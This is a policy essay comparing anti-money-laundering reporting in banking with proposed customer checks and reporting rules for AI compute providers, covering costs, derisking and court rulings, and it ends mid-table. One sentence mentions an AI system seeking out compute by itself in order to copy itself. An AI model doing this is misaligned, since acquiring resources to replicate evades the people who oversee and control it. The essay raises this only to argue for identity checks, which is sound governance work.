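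Surveys of compliance with all banking rules show a similar gap. CSBS's *Smaller banks have greater compliance burden, according to St. Louis Fed Report* describes a study of more than 1,000 banks. Compliance accounted for nearly 10 percent of noninterest expenses at banks with less than $100 million in assets and just over 5 percent at banks with $1 billion to $10 billion. If GAO's 2 percent is typical, AML rules account for about a fifth of the smallest banks' compliance costs.

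In *Too Small to Scale*, Siems and Ross used ten years of data from the same survey, which state bank supervisors run. They found that the smallest quarter of community banks spent 11 to 15.5 percent of payroll on compliance, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the largest quarter. The gap was widest for consultants, probably because large banks can do more of that work themselves. Siems and Ross suspect that these costs have pushed small banks to merge, but they acknowledge that the figures are self-reported and that a correlation cannot prove the costs caused the mergers.

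### Customers who are not worth checking

The banks GAO studied passed part of the cost of compliance to customers by limiting higher-risk services instead of charging fees. In the extreme case, called derisking, a bank drops a whole class of customers because checking them costs more than they bring in.

Suppose a company that sends migrants' wages home brings its bank $4,000 a year in profit before compliance costs. The bank cannot see who the company's own customers are, so it may need to review the company's AML program, read its audits and visit its offices. If that costs $6,000, the bank loses money on the account even if the company is honest. Keeping only the safest companies would mean paying for these reviews to identify them, while dropping all of them costs nothing and removes the risk of a fine.

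One credit union in GAO's sample kept such customers. It had less than $200 million in assets but filed 17,691 currency transaction reports in 2018, many of them for members with money services businesses. The eight other institutions outside the top two filed fewer than 1,900 combined.

Remittance companies have lost bank accounts in several countries. In 2013 Barclays moved to close the accounts of many British money transfer firms. One of them, Dahabshiil, a main channel for money to Somalia, won a temporary injunction against the closure. In the United States, GAO examined the issue after the World Bank and others reported that money transmitters were losing access to banks.

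Charities face delayed transfers more often than closed accounts. In a 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network, an advocacy group, about two-thirds of American nonprofits working abroad reported banking problems. Slow transfers and higher fees were common, while only 6 percent had lost an account. A delay of several weeks may still be very harmful for a charity that buys food in a war zone.

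Correspondent banks hold accounts for foreign banks so that those banks can make payments in another currency. According to the Bank for International Settlements, the number of active correspondents fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, even though the value of payments rose. Some of this decline may reflect the business becoming concentrated in fewer banks. But the decline was sharper in countries with weak controls on illicit money, as one would expect if compliance were part of the cause.

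People disagree about how many of these closures AML rules cause. Banks also drop customers because of fraud, bad publicity or low profits. A 2023 Treasury strategy named profitability as the main factor, but the cost of checking an account can itself make the account unprofitable. In a study of the southwest border, GAO found that banks did consider AML concerns when deciding whom to serve, and that regulators had not assessed the full range of AML factors that might lead banks to drop customers or close branches.

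FinCEN offers an upper limit on the number of people shut out of banking, which is the roughly 4.2 percent of American households, or 5.6 million, that had no bank account in 2023. Many of them had reasons unrelated to AML. But the limit counts only households with no account, so it leaves out families that lost one account and opened another, as well as every affected company, charity and foreign bank. Asking customers why they lost an account would not reliably show how many cases were due to AML either, because a bank is not allowed to tell them about an SAR.

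Judge and Kashyap describe a three-way conflict between effective AML rules, civil liberties and access to financial services, though they think the system could improve a good deal before it had to trade one for another. For example, a bank that collected more information might be able to keep more of its risky customers, but those customers would have less privacy.

### What checks would cost a compute provider

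Egan and Heim expected a compute scheme to be cheap because it would affect few customers and providers. Their reasoning is convincing for the largest contracts, where even a thorough check would cost a negligible amount.

The weaker part is the assumption that costs depend on how many customers a provider reports. At the banks GAO studied, most of the cost of SARs came from monitoring and investigating, not from filing. A compute provider looking for split projects would also have to examine many customers it never reports. Adding up chip-hours from billing records should cost very little, like filing a CTR. Working out whether five accounts belong to the same developer, or whether a customer's owner has ties to a foreign military, is closer to the work behind an SAR.

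The market also includes resellers and many more providers than the five Egan and Heim named. Companies such as CoreWeave and Lambda specialize in renting out AI chips, and marketplaces such as Vast.ai let owners of a few machines rent them to strangers. A high threshold would exempt most of these firms' customers, but the November 2026 export rule can apply to a data center with as few as 758 H100 chips.

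The table shows how a fixed cost would affect providers of different sizes. It assumes that a compliance officer, legal advice, ownership databases and an audit together cost $500,000 a year, and that every chip earns $2 an hour around the clock.

| Chips | Yearly revenue | Compliance as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 758 | $13.3 million | 3.8 percent |
| 10,000 | $175 million | 0.3 percent |
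| 100,000 | $1.75 billion | 0.03 percent |

A large provider would spend more than $500,000 because it has more customers to check, so the true gap would be smaller. But even if the largest provider spent ten times as much, its share would be less than a tenth of the smallest one's. A small company might give up some of its customers, sell itself to a larger one or ignore the rule. Regulators would have the most trouble catching companies that ignored the rule, since there would be many small ones to inspect.

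Official estimates of the burden of compute rules can be very narrow. The banks GAO studied needed more than an hour to collect and review information for an ordinary company account, whereas BIS estimated about 17 minutes of paperwork for each license application under its January 2026 chip rule. Like FinCEN's estimate of 1.98 hours for a suspicious activity report, the BIS figure seems to leave out most of the work done before filling in the form.

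A rule without a threshold, such as the Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal, would require identity checks on even the smallest foreign customers. If a foreign student rents a server for $5 a month and a check costs $15, the average at the banks GAO reviewed, the provider needs three months of revenue to pay for it. Automated checks could cost less, but a provider might still find it easier to stop accepting small foreign customers.

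### Which compute customers would lose access first

Resellers are in much the same position as remittance companies. A large cloud company cannot see a reseller's customers, but under the January 2024 proposal it would have had to act on suspected abuse by those customers. It might find a big reseller worth supervising, but probably not a small one with customers in 20 countries. If it dropped the small reseller, everyone who rented through it would lose their supplier.

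Customers from particular countries would be the next easiest to drop, because a provider can filter them by address. The November 2026 rule is partly meant to make providers drop Chinese companies, but turning away those the rule allows them to serve is derisking. The rule appears to count these companies together, so a data center that already rents 750 H100s to them would need a license to rent out eight more. At $2 an hour, those eight chips would bring in about $140,000 a year. The operator may well refuse a small Chinese chatbot company to avoid applying for a license that covers all its Chinese customers.

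Providers might refuse start-ups whose ownership is hard to trace. A new company in Singapore with investors in several countries has no record of past business and may not know who is behind each fund. The provider gains little from one small contract and could face penalties for being wrong about who owns the company. When chips are scarce, it loses almost nothing by refusing, because another customer will take them. If chips stood idle, the provider would have more reason to do the checks, but also to do them carelessly.

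Academics are probably safer under most of these schemes. A university is easy to identify, and its projects rarely come near the threshold Egan and Heim proposed. The November rule is based on where a company has its headquarters, so a Chinese doctoral student using a British university's account should not count toward the limit. A cautious provider could refuse the student anyway, and researchers who rent small amounts of compute with a personal credit card would have no institution to vouch for them.

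These predictions are based on banking, and a regulator could test them cheaply. It could require providers to record each customer they refuse or drop, with the country, order size and main reason, and publish the totals every year. Confidentiality rules would have to let providers give their real reasons, or the figures would be as hard to interpret as those on closed bank accounts.

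## How courts have judged financial reporting

Courts have mostly let Congress decide whether financial reports do enough against crime to be worth having. When courts have blocked a reporting rule, it was usually because an agency had exceeded its powers, skipped a required procedure or ignored the costs. Weak evidence of results has sometimes counted against a rule, but has seldom decided the case.

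### Why bank records are not the customer's private papers

In 1972 a bankers' association, a civil liberties group and several bank customers sued to stop the Treasury from enforcing the BSA. A lower court held that requiring domestic cash reports violated the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974).

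The justices considered some of the same points as the four-step proportionality test, though they did not use the test itself. They accepted that fighting crime was a legitimate aim and relied on Congress's finding that the reports would be highly useful to investigators. The rules were too new to have produced results, and the justices did not ask for a forecast or ask whether a less intrusive measure would have worked. They applied a lenient standard from a 1950 case, under which an agency can demand information from a company if the agency has the legal authority, the request is clear and the information is reasonably relevant. The burden seemed acceptable because the reports covered only unusually large cash transactions.

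The Court did not rule on the customers' own privacy claim, because none of them had said they made cash transactions large enough to report. Two justices in the six-to-three majority warned that significantly extending the reporting requirements would raise "substantial and difficult constitutional questions."

*United States v. Miller* (1976) dealt with a bank customer's objection. Treasury agents suspected Mitch Miller of running an unregistered whiskey still and used grand jury subpoenas to get copies of his checks, deposit slips and statements from two banks. The banks did not tell him. Miller argued that the banks had kept the copies only because the BSA required it.

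The Court held that the documents were the banks' business records, not Miller's private papers. He had voluntarily given the information to the banks, whose employees saw it in the ordinary course of their work. Anyone who reveals their affairs to another person takes the risk that the other person will tell the government. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine.

The doctrine largely explains why evidence of results has mattered little in American cases. If a customer has no constitutionally protected interest in the records, a court has no reason to weigh the intrusion against the benefits. Congress gave customers some protection in the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978, which often requires the government to notify them before it gets their records. But the act does not apply to reports that banks must file under the BSA.

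### What *Carpenter* changed and left open

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to extend the doctrine to cell phone location records. Investigators had obtained 127 days of these records on Timothy Carpenter, a robbery suspect, from his wireless carriers. The Court held, five to four, that investigators generally need a warrant for such records. It reasoned that the records reveal a great deal about a person's life, and that people don't share them voluntarily, because phones create them automatically and few people can manage without a phone.

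The majority called its decision narrow, left *Miller* in place, and did not say which other records held by companies might be sensitive enough to require a warrant. Financial records are an obvious candidate, since a year of card payments can reveal a person's doctor, religion and politics, and it is hard to live without a bank account.

Lower courts have mostly declined to go that far. Federal appeals courts ruled in 2020 and 2024 that customers of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase had no protected interest in its records of their accounts. The Supreme Court declined to review the second ruling in 2025.

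### The $200 border order

The most successful recent challenges concern FinCEN's cash reporting orders near the Mexican border. A 1988 law lets the Treasury issue temporary orders requiring extra reporting in a particular area. Earlier orders arose from specific investigations. In 1991, for example, the Treasury set a $100 threshold for one Houston money transmitter after an informant uncovered evidence of wrongdoing. A 2014 order for the Los Angeles Fashion District followed raids in which agents seized more than $90 million in cash.

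The March 2025 order was much broader. It required every money services business in 30 zip codes in Texas and California to report cash transactions above $200. More than a million people lived in those zip codes.

A trade association and Texas businesses sued, and in May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas blocked enforcement against them (*Texas Association of Money Services Businesses v. Bondi*, 2025). The judge found that the order probably violated the Fourth Amendment. In *Shultz*, the Supreme Court had approved reports on abnormally large transactions, but this order covered most of what the businesses did. The judge also cited the warning in *Carpenter* against extending old precedents uncritically, and declined to apply *Miller* to everyday transactions.

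The judge compared the order to "using a blunderbuss to target a fly," and its burden was unusually easy to show. Five of the businesses estimated that their combined reports would rise from about 60 a month to about 20,000. FinCEN estimated that filers of this kind spend 24 minutes on each report, so 20,000 reports would take 8,000 hours a month, enough work for about 50 full-time employees.

The judge then looked for evidence that the order would work, and found very little:

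- FinCEN had no estimate of how much of the businesses' trade was criminal.
- It had chosen zip codes partly because they already produced many CTRs, but had no evidence that those places also had more prosecutions.
- It had not considered that cartels could use a business in the next zip code.
- The government conceded that it did not know whether FinCEN could act on all the new reports.

One of FinCEN's own sources suggested that moving $1 million across the border would take about 2,564 transfers of average size.

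This is the clearest example of weak evidence counting against a reporting rule. But the judge assessed the file FinCEN had compiled to justify the order, not everything known about cash reports. FinCEN could have cited the few dozen cases a year that tax investigators open from CTRs, although those come mostly from the $10,000 rule and would not have shown that a $200 threshold was sensible.

In July 2026, the Ninth Circuit upheld a similar injunction in *Novedades y Servicios, Inc. v. FinCEN* without deciding the Fourth Amendment question. It relied on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which governs how federal agencies make rules. The court found that the order was probably actually a rule, because it applied to a whole category of businesses rather than settling a dispute with a particular one. FinCEN therefore should have invited public comments first.

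FinCEN had also failed to consider what compliance would cost. Its only evidence to the contrary was a heavily redacted draft memo dated "March XX," and the government could not confirm that anyone had relied on it. Novedades, a small San Diego shop that usually has one person on duty, expected at least 14 extra hours of paperwork a day. In the week the order was in force, the owner lost more than half of the customers she explained the new requirements to, and a competitor outside the area it covered was a five-minute drive away.

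The government argued that the order would make the public safer. According to McDermott's *Ninth Circuit affirms injunction against FinCEN Border GTO* (2026), the court called this speculative and noted that the government had not explained why its other investigative tools were inadequate. The dissenting judge thought Novedades had not proved it faced irreparable harm. The civil liberties site Papers, Please! (2026) regretted that neither California court had addressed the rights of the customers named in the reports.

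The Fifth Circuit upheld the Texas injunction on December 7, 2026. Chief Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod wrote that FinCEN "simply plucked the number out of thin air," according to Raw Story's *Deep-red court torches Trump's cartel crackdown over number 'plucked from thin air'* (2026). The agency's memo had identified only two cases of cartels laundering money through such businesses, neither on the border. The panel also found that FinCEN had probably broken the law by not inviting comments. At the hearing a year earlier, Elrod had called the choice of places "random," Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Grilled on Reporting Order Targeting Border Businesses* (2025) reports.

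These rulings are preliminary, so the courts decided only that the businesses would probably win. An Arizona business challenged the later $1,000 version of the order in April 2026, according to Orrick's *Money services business challenges FinCEN's southwest border reporting order* (2026). Morrison Foerster reports that FinCEN dropped Arizona and California when it renewed the order in September. The new order still applies to a whole category of businesses, so the Ninth Circuit's reasoning seems to count against it too.

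### The real estate rule

FinCEN did invite comments on its residential real estate rule, but lost in court for a different reason. The rule required reports on homes transferred to companies and certain trusts without a loan from a lender subject to anti-money-laundering rules, according to Money Laundering News' *FinCEN's Residential Real Estate Rulemaking Vacated* (2026). A buyer who pays cash through a shell company avoids the checks a mortgage lender would make.

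On March 19, 2026, a federal judge in Texas struck down FinCEN's residential real estate reporting rule nationwide in *Flowers Title Companies v. Bessent*. The Bank Secrecy Act lets the Treasury require reports on suspicious transactions, but the judge found that FinCEN had not shown why every sale the rule covered was suspicious, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN Issues Updated FAQs Following Vacatur of Residential Real Estate Reporting Rule*. The judge also rejected FinCEN's argument that a separate, mainly procedural provision gave it the power to require the reports.

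FinCEN appealed in May. A Florida judge had earlier reached the opposite conclusion, according to Gibson Dunn's *FinCEN's Residential Real Estate Reporting Rule Vacated Nationwide*, so the question remains unsettled. The dispute also concerns the agency's powers, and Congress could explicitly authorize the reports without producing better evidence that they reduce crime.

A reporting requirement is much harder to defeat in court when a law explicitly imposes it. Congress passed such a law in the Corporate Transparency Act, which expressly required companies to report their owners. In October 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear two challenges to the act, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Corporate Transparency Act Challenges*.

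### Two European rulings

European judges apply the proportionality test more openly, but they have not demanded much evidence of results either. In *Michaud v. France* (2012), a Paris lawyer challenged French rules requiring lawyers to report suspicions about their clients. The European Court of Human Rights agreed that the duty interfered with his right to respect for private life and correspondence, which gives special protection to lawyer-client communications.

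The court accepted that preventing crime was a legitimate aim. It treated the reporting duty as a reasonable means to that aim, pointing to international agreements and FATF's standards. It did not require France to show how many launderers lawyers' reports had helped to catch.

The judges looked more closely at whether the duty went too far, and found no violation because it had two limits. Lawyers had to report only when they took part in certain transactions, such as buying property for a client, and not when they defended somebody in court. They also sent their reports to the head of their bar association, who checked that the law required a report before passing it to the authorities.

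In November 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down a provision that opened registers of company owners to the general public. One of the two challengers, an owner identified as WM, had argued that publication would put him and his family at risk of kidnapping.

| Step | What the court decided | What it relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate aim | Preventing laundering and terrorist financing could justify even a serious intrusion | The purpose stated in the law |
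| Suitability | Public access could help by making it harder to hide | A plausible explanation, without figures |
| Necessity | Access for everyone went further than strictly necessary | An earlier law had limited access to people with a "legitimate interest" |
| Balance | The added benefit did not justify the greater intrusion | Anyone could copy and keep the data, and owners had few safeguards |

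The European Commission had defended public access partly because "legitimate interest" was hard to define. The court replied that this difficulty did not justify giving everyone access. Journalists and campaign groups working against money laundering could still have a legitimate interest. The authorities and banks kept their access, so companies still had to report their owners.

In both cases, the judges gave more weight to evidence about the rule's design than to evidence about crime. They asked who had to report, who could see the information and whether a narrower version was available. A government can answer those questions before a rule has produced any results.

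### Who can see the stored reports

FinCEN's database would raise some of the same concerns about access. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Audit of FinCEN's Management of BSA Data* (2026) found that in 2019 about 14,000 people outside FinCEN could search the reports through FinCEN's own system. About 35,000 more could use complete copies of the data that FinCEN had given to 11 agencies.

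FinCEN started providing these copies in 2005 but kept no record of why. It was supposed to weigh the benefits and risks of each agency's request, but it did not document these reviews, and it never checked whether the agencies still needed the data. The public notice that explains how FinCEN uses the reports did not mention the copies. FinCEN believed it had an agreement with one of the agencies, but there was no signed agreement. It also had no signed agreement with 11 other agencies whose staff searched the reports on computers at FinCEN's office.

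The findings are mostly about paperwork, and some are old, but most searches of the reports now go through these copies. FinCEN accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations and says it has updated more than 70 percent of its agreements. It plans to reassess every five years whether each agency still needs a copy. The inspector general has not verified these changes.

The best-known leak came from inside FinCEN. In September 2020, BuzzFeed News and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published stories based on more than 2,100 SARs, covering some $2 trillion in transactions. Natalie Mayflower Sours Edwards, a senior FinCEN adviser, had given SARs to a reporter, and a judge sentenced her to six months in prison in 2021. Better agreements with other agencies would not have stopped her, because she already had access as an employee. The stories raised serious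 questions about how large banks dealt with suspected criminals, but they also revealed suspicions about people who had not been charged.

Companies that collect identity documents can also lose them in data breaches. In *'Know Your Customer' in the Digital Age*, Paterson cites the breach at the Australian telecom company Optus and warns that customer checks lead firms to keep more personal information for longer.

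### What a challenger could use against a compute rule

The table lists the main arguments from these cases and the kind of compute rule that would be most vulnerable to each.

| Argument | How it has fared | Most vulnerable compute rule |
|---|---|---|
| The reports do little against crime | Rarely decisive, but it helped against the $200 order | One that the agency adopts with almost no supporting evidence |
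| Customers' records are private | Failed in *Miller*, though a Texas trial judge accepted a version in 2025 | One that demands customers' code or data |
| The agency skipped public comment or ignored costs | Succeeded against the $200 order | One that is subject to the APA |
| The law does not authorize the reports | Succeeded in Texas and failed in Florida | One that stretches an older law |
| Too many people can see the data | Succeeded in the EU | A public register of compute customers |

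The APA arguments would be of little use against the 2026 chip rules. Congress exempted export controls from the APA's comment requirement and from its provision that lets courts strike down arbitrary rules. A data center owner who thinks BIS chose 12,000,000 TPP arbitrarily would have to argue that the rule exceeds the export control statute or violates the Constitution.

The January 2024 proposal on cloud customers relied on emergency powers and has no such blanket exemption. BIS asked for comments on it, but a court could still examine whether BIS had considered the cost to small providers. The argument from the real estate case would be harder to repeat, because the emergency powers law explicitly allows the government to demand reports on the transactions it covers. The dispute would be over whether renting out a server counts as a covered transaction.

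The number of customers a rule covers would matter under the Fourth Amendment. Egan and Heim's scheme would apply to a few customers spending tens of millions of dollars, which fits *Shultz*'s description of abnormally large transactions. A rule that covered every foreign account would look more like the $200 order. A fixed threshold might also come to resemble that order if it applied to a few companies at first and to thousands ten years later, although inflation has widened the cash report in the same way and courts have not struck it down.

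Privacy claims would probably fail for bills, chip-hours and payment details, which are ordinary business records like those in *Miller*. They would probably be stronger for code and training data. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that people keep their Fourth Amendment protection for emails stored with a provider, and a customer's files on a rented server seem at least as private.

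Many of the people most affected could not make these claims, because foreigners outside the United States generally have no Fourth Amendment rights. The provider would have to sue over its own burden, as the money services businesses did. A small data center might convince a judge that compliance would ruin it, but a company as large as Microsoft could not.

A challenger is therefore unlikely to defeat a compute rule just by showing that bank reports have had disappointing results. That evidence may be more useful while an agency subject to the APA is still taking comments on the rule. The agency would have to respond to serious objections, for instance that investigators open only a small share of CTRs, and a court could set the rule aside if the agency ignored them.

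## How far the banking evidence carries over to compute

Opponents of compute rules could turn the banking record into an argument from precedent:

1. Bank reporting has shown little effect on crime, at a high cost.
2. Reporting on compute would work in much the same way.
3. A government that wants to copy a costly system with little to show for it should first have better evidence than the original can offer.

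If all three premises are true, governments should wait for better evidence before they impose reporting duties on compute providers.

This version of the argument is a reconstruction. The closest published argument is in comments by the Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group, on the Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal. The coalition found "zero substantial evidence in the record" that identity checks on cloud customers would improve security. It added that in three years nobody had shown that banks' know-your-customer rules were even a useful comparison.

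Some supporters of compute rules draw the opposite lesson from banking. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which sets out an international system for pausing AI development, calls KYC checks on compute "a natural extension of its success in finance." Its example of serious enforcement is the $1.3 billion fine that the US Treasury imposed on TD Bank in 2024. The fine shows that regulators can punish a bank, but they imposed it because the bank's controls had failed, so it is poor evidence that the checks succeed.

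### Has bank reporting failed?

The claim that anti-money-laundering rules are expensive is fairly secure, since American banks and credit unions alone probably spend about $5 billion a year complying with them. The claim that the rules achieve little is less secure. Nobody has shown a large effect, but the data behind estimates such as Pol's are too poor to rule one out.

Judge and Kashyap go further and write that there is "no doubt" the American system makes a difference in deterring crime. They base this on an imagined country with no AML rules, where investigators would have to spend more to achieve less. That is plausible, but most of their evidence concerns how often investigators use the reports, which is weak evidence of deterrence. They also think the system falls far short of what it could achieve.

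One example from banking is especially relevant to compute. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, FinCEN told banks how sanctioned Russians might try to hide assets. Later that year it analyzed about 7,000 reports and found 454 that described transactions linked to oligarchs, senior officials and people under sanctions. Most of the 454 mentioned FinCEN's guidance. This suggests that banks file more useful reports when the government tells them whom it is looking for and then reads what they file, though it does not show how many assets the reports helped to freeze.

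Another of their examples, the duty to report large foreign accounts, is less encouraging. The Bank Secrecy Act has imposed this duty on Americans since 1970. After the IRS began offering reduced penalties in 2009 to people who came forward, more than 100,000 taxpayers disclosed secret offshore accounts, and the government collected over $11 billion in taxes, interest and penalties. Many people will evidently ignore a duty to report on themselves if they think the government cannot tell. A rule like the one the Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 would similarly require AI developers with their own chips to report on themselves.

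### Would compute reporting work the same way?

The January 2024 proposal deliberately resembled banking rules. Mayer Brown (2024) compared it to the customer identification program that Congress required of banks after the September 11 attacks, under which a bank must be able to form "a reasonable belief" that it knows who each customer is. The Consumer Choice Center (2024), an advocacy group, objected that online services would have to collect information "akin to bank accounts and financial transactions." BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, is more sympathetic to the idea but expects some of the same problems as in banking: extra costs, barriers for some customers and a loss of privacy. The banking evidence seems a good guide for a rule that covers every foreign account.

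It is a weaker guide to a scheme for the largest customers, because compute differs from money in several ways.

The clearest difference is scale. If 50 developers each reported once a quarter, the government would receive 200 reports a year, compared with the 28.7 million FinCEN received in fiscal year 2025. Two officials could spend more than two working days on each report. The low volume favors compute reporting, but only while the threshold is high. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition noted that Commerce's low estimate for its January 2024 proposal was 25 affected providers, while the industry category that best fit the definition contained more than 17,000 firms. Commerce expected to need two full-time employees to monitor compliance, so each would have had 12 or 13 firms to watch on the low estimate and about 8,500 if the whole category counted.

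Having few cases also makes it harder to learn whether a scheme works. The IRS can calculate what share of its 2,792 new investigations began with a bank report, but a compute regulator might see one serious case in ten years, too few for a meaningful percentage.

Compute also depends on physical equipment. A launderer can switch between cash, property, gold and cryptocurrency, but a developer who needs thousands of linked chips has few substitutes. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers with a capacity above 10 megawatts, which was enough for a large training run in 2023. Inspectors could visit that many buildings. This favors compute rules too, but the advantage is limited because a customer can rent chips in another country without moving anything. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* also acknowledges that factories make millions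 of AI chips a year and that the chips are easy to carry.

Police can sometimes seize laundered money years after the crime, but a trained model is data, and once people have copied it, no government can recover every copy. A report about a dangerous training run is therefore most valuable before the run ends. Investigators mostly search old bank reports after they have a suspect. The main defense of unread bank reports, that somebody may need them later, is therefore weaker for compute.

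Suspicion reports carry over poorly from banking to compute because there is no settled crime for the provider to detect. The January 2024 proposal would have required reports on large models with capabilities that could aid malicious cyber activity. According to the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, that description could cover something as simple as generating phone numbers to dial, so providers would have had to treat every foreign customer's AI work as reportable. Commerce planned to publish a technical definition later, but without one, providers would have had a strong incentive to file defensively, as banks do. Reports based on a fixed amount of compute avoid this problem, and it is less serious for export controls, which define the offense.

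A compute scheme can also have an easier aim than catching offenders. Egan and Heim wanted officials to know which companies were working at the frontier of AI, so that they could discuss risks with those companies and check whether the companies were keeping their voluntary safety commitments. A regulator could measure its success by counting how many large new models it had known about before their release. FinCEN can't measure its success this way, because launderers don't disclose the laundering it missed.

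This difference favors compute reporting, with two reservations. First, the leading developers announce their models anyway, so a report adds something only if it comes earlier, contains more detail or reveals a developer nobody had noticed. Second, an agency can hardly fail at an aim as modest as awareness, because it could file away 200 accurate reports a year and call the scheme a success even if no one was safer as a result.

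Data centers that developers own are the biggest gap in any scheme based on rental. Judge and Kashyap argue that launderers tend to use the weakest part of the system, and they cite a method by Michael Freeman and Moyara Ruehsen for finding it, which compares channels by capacity, risk of detection, simplicity, cost and speed. Applied to compute, the method suggests that checks on American cloud companies would push rich developers to buy thousands of their own chips, which is slow and expensive but offers privacy and a large capacity. Poorer developers would rent abroad, which is quicker.

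*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes covering owned data centers by registering every high-performance chip when it leaves the factory, recording each change of owner and auditing the buildings where the chips end up. That could close much of the gap, but it would be a far larger undertaking than asking cloud companies about their customers. It also has little to do with banking, since the proposal's closer comparisons are with nuclear inspections and the tracking of minerals from conflict zones.

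Bank rules assume that a person is behind every account. Egan and Heim mention that an AI system might seek out compute by itself, for instance to copy itself, and suggest checking that every customer is a legitimate legal entity. This is an argument for identity checks on small accounts too, because such a system might need far less compute than their threshold. But the system could also use somebody else's account. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services* describes a "robust criminal market" for stolen cloud logins, many of them for accounts their owners no longer use.

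Banks see fraud and drug money every day, whereas the worst harm from AI may happen once or never. This makes even a small reduction in risk valuable, but it also means nobody could observe the reduction.

The banking evidence therefore applies most to identity checks on every account and to reports based on vague suspicion. It applies least to reports from a few developers triggered by a fixed amount of compute, because the main problems with those reports, such as owned data centers and better algorithms, have only loose parallels in banking.

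### What each side gets right

Egan and Heim make the best case for acting early. The government cannot design good rules for a market it cannot see, and a scheme that starts small would teach officials how AI development works before they face harder decisions. It would also let a provider cut off a customer who turned out to be dangerous. Commerce could begin with light checks for ordinary customers and reserve full due diligence for the largest. Microsoft had already called for KYC checks in this area, so the scheme would have had at least one important industry supporter. But Microsoft could easily afford checks that some of its smaller competitors could not.

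Starting early has a further benefit that Egan and Heim do not mention. A regulator that begins collecting reports while the market is small will have a record of normal customers to compare the culprit with after the first serious incident.

On the other side, the Internet Infrastructure Coalition relies heavily on a 2023 report to the president by the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee. The committee concluded that checking foreign customers' identities "would be unlikely to decrease" their abuse of American infrastructure. Attackers could use stolen identities, break into a legitimate customer's servers or move to an uncooperative provider abroad. The committee also warned that the market in false identities would grow to meet the demand. It had received no briefing on any rigorous study of the tradeoffs, so its conclusion was an informed judgment.

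The coalition adds that money spent collecting passports cannot go to better defenses, such as software that detects when an account's activity becomes unusual. This may be its best point, because companies already use such software and it relies on what customers do rather than what they claim to be.

The coalition's figures on cost are less convincing. Commerce estimated that an identity check would take 20 minutes and cost $39. The coalition cites a survey of global banks by Fenergo, a company that sells compliance software, in which a KYC review took 31 to 210 days and cost $500 to $4,500. But Commerce's $39 falls within the $5 to $44 that GAO found for a new bank account. Most of the banks in the Fenergo survey carried out 2,000 to 4,000 reviews a month, and nearly all had KYC teams of at least 500 people. That is at most about eight reviews per person a month, so the reviews probably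 concerned large corporate clients. Commerce's estimate looks reasonable for a student renting one server and much too low for a company with several layers of owners.

Banks' costs can be a useful guide to cloud companies' costs because tracing a company's owners is much the same job for both. Banks may still be a poor comparison for detecting misuse, since finding a launderer is quite unlike finding a hacker.

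One of the coalition's members estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up an identification program. For a provider with 758 H100 chips, each earning $2 an hour, $1 million would be about 8 percent of one year's revenue.

Most of these objections concern hackers who rent cheap servers, the original reason for the rule, and have less force against a scheme for the largest AI customers. A thief with a stolen login might get a few machines for a weekend, but would find it much harder to rent thousands of chips for three months, because a sales team would negotiate the contract and the account's real owner would notice the bill. Sara Friedman of Inside Cybersecurity reported that Commerce received nearly 500 comments on the proposal. Some of the industry's comments favored narrowing it. BSA, the software industry's trade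 association, asked for a more targeted rule with lower costs.

### How much evidence should come first?

A rule that has never operated has no results, so if opponents insist on results first, they rule out every new measure, including good ones. It would be fairer to ask for evidence that a government can gather beforehand. The government could pay a few providers to try the checks and record the cost, send them test customers with hidden owners, and give officials invented reports to see whether they pick out the dangerous ones.

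How much evidence to demand also depends on how easily the government could undo a mistake. The banking record is discouraging because Congress and the Treasury have mostly added duties. Individual compute rules have been easier to reverse. In January 2025, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for advanced chips around the world. It announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 export rule formally removed most of it.

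That reversal weakens the case for waiting, but for the 18 months in between, companies could not be sure which parts of the old rule still applied, according to Morrison Foerster. The firm also says that controls overall have expanded steadily since October 2022, "albeit in fits and starts." BIS may drop particular rules while the system keeps growing, much as the banking rules did.

The argument from precedent is therefore a good reason for governments not to copy the whole banking system, but it is not a good reason to reject a small scheme that they could test beforehand and end if it failed.

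### When a small reduction in risk would be enough

Supporters can reply that the stakes are too high to wait. A simple calculation shows how little a scheme would have to achieve:

required cut in the yearly chance of harm = yearly cost ÷ size of the harm

If a scheme costs $100 million a year and the disaster it aims to prevent would cause $1 trillion in harm, it would pay for itself by cutting the yearly chance of disaster by 0.01 percentage points ($100 million divided by $1 trillion). That would be a drop from 1 percent to 0.99 percent, for example. The scheme would need to cut the chance by 0.1 percentage points if it cost $1 billion a year, or if it still cost $100 million but the harm were only $100 billion.

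However, nobody could check whether the scheme had achieved this reduction. To tell a yearly chance of 1 percent from one of 0.99 percent with the usual statistical confidence, a researcher would need about 15 million years of records with the scheme and another 15 million without it. A supporter can therefore assert the reduction without evidence. The same calculation would justify spending $100 million a year to register everyone who buys a machine learning textbook, if somebody claimed that this reduced the risk by 0.01 percentage points. Supporters of a hundred such schemes could together claim to have eliminated a 1 percent risk, at a cost of $10 billion a year.

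A scheme could also increase expected harm. If identity checks drove a reckless developer to a country where nobody monitored it, and this raised the yearly chance of disaster by 0.01 percentage points, the scheme would add $100 million a year in expected harm to its $100 million cost.

Judge and Kashyap think conventional cost-benefit analysis is of limited value for bank reporting because it depends on quantities that are very hard to measure. They still think it is worth attempting because it can reveal where a system is weak. Their view counts against both supporters who treat the break-even calculation as proof and critics who would reject a rule only because nobody can put a price on its benefits.

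A more useful approach is to break the claimed reduction into the steps that would have to succeed. The percentages below are invented for illustration.

| Step | Chance of success | How a regulator could test it |
|---|---|---|
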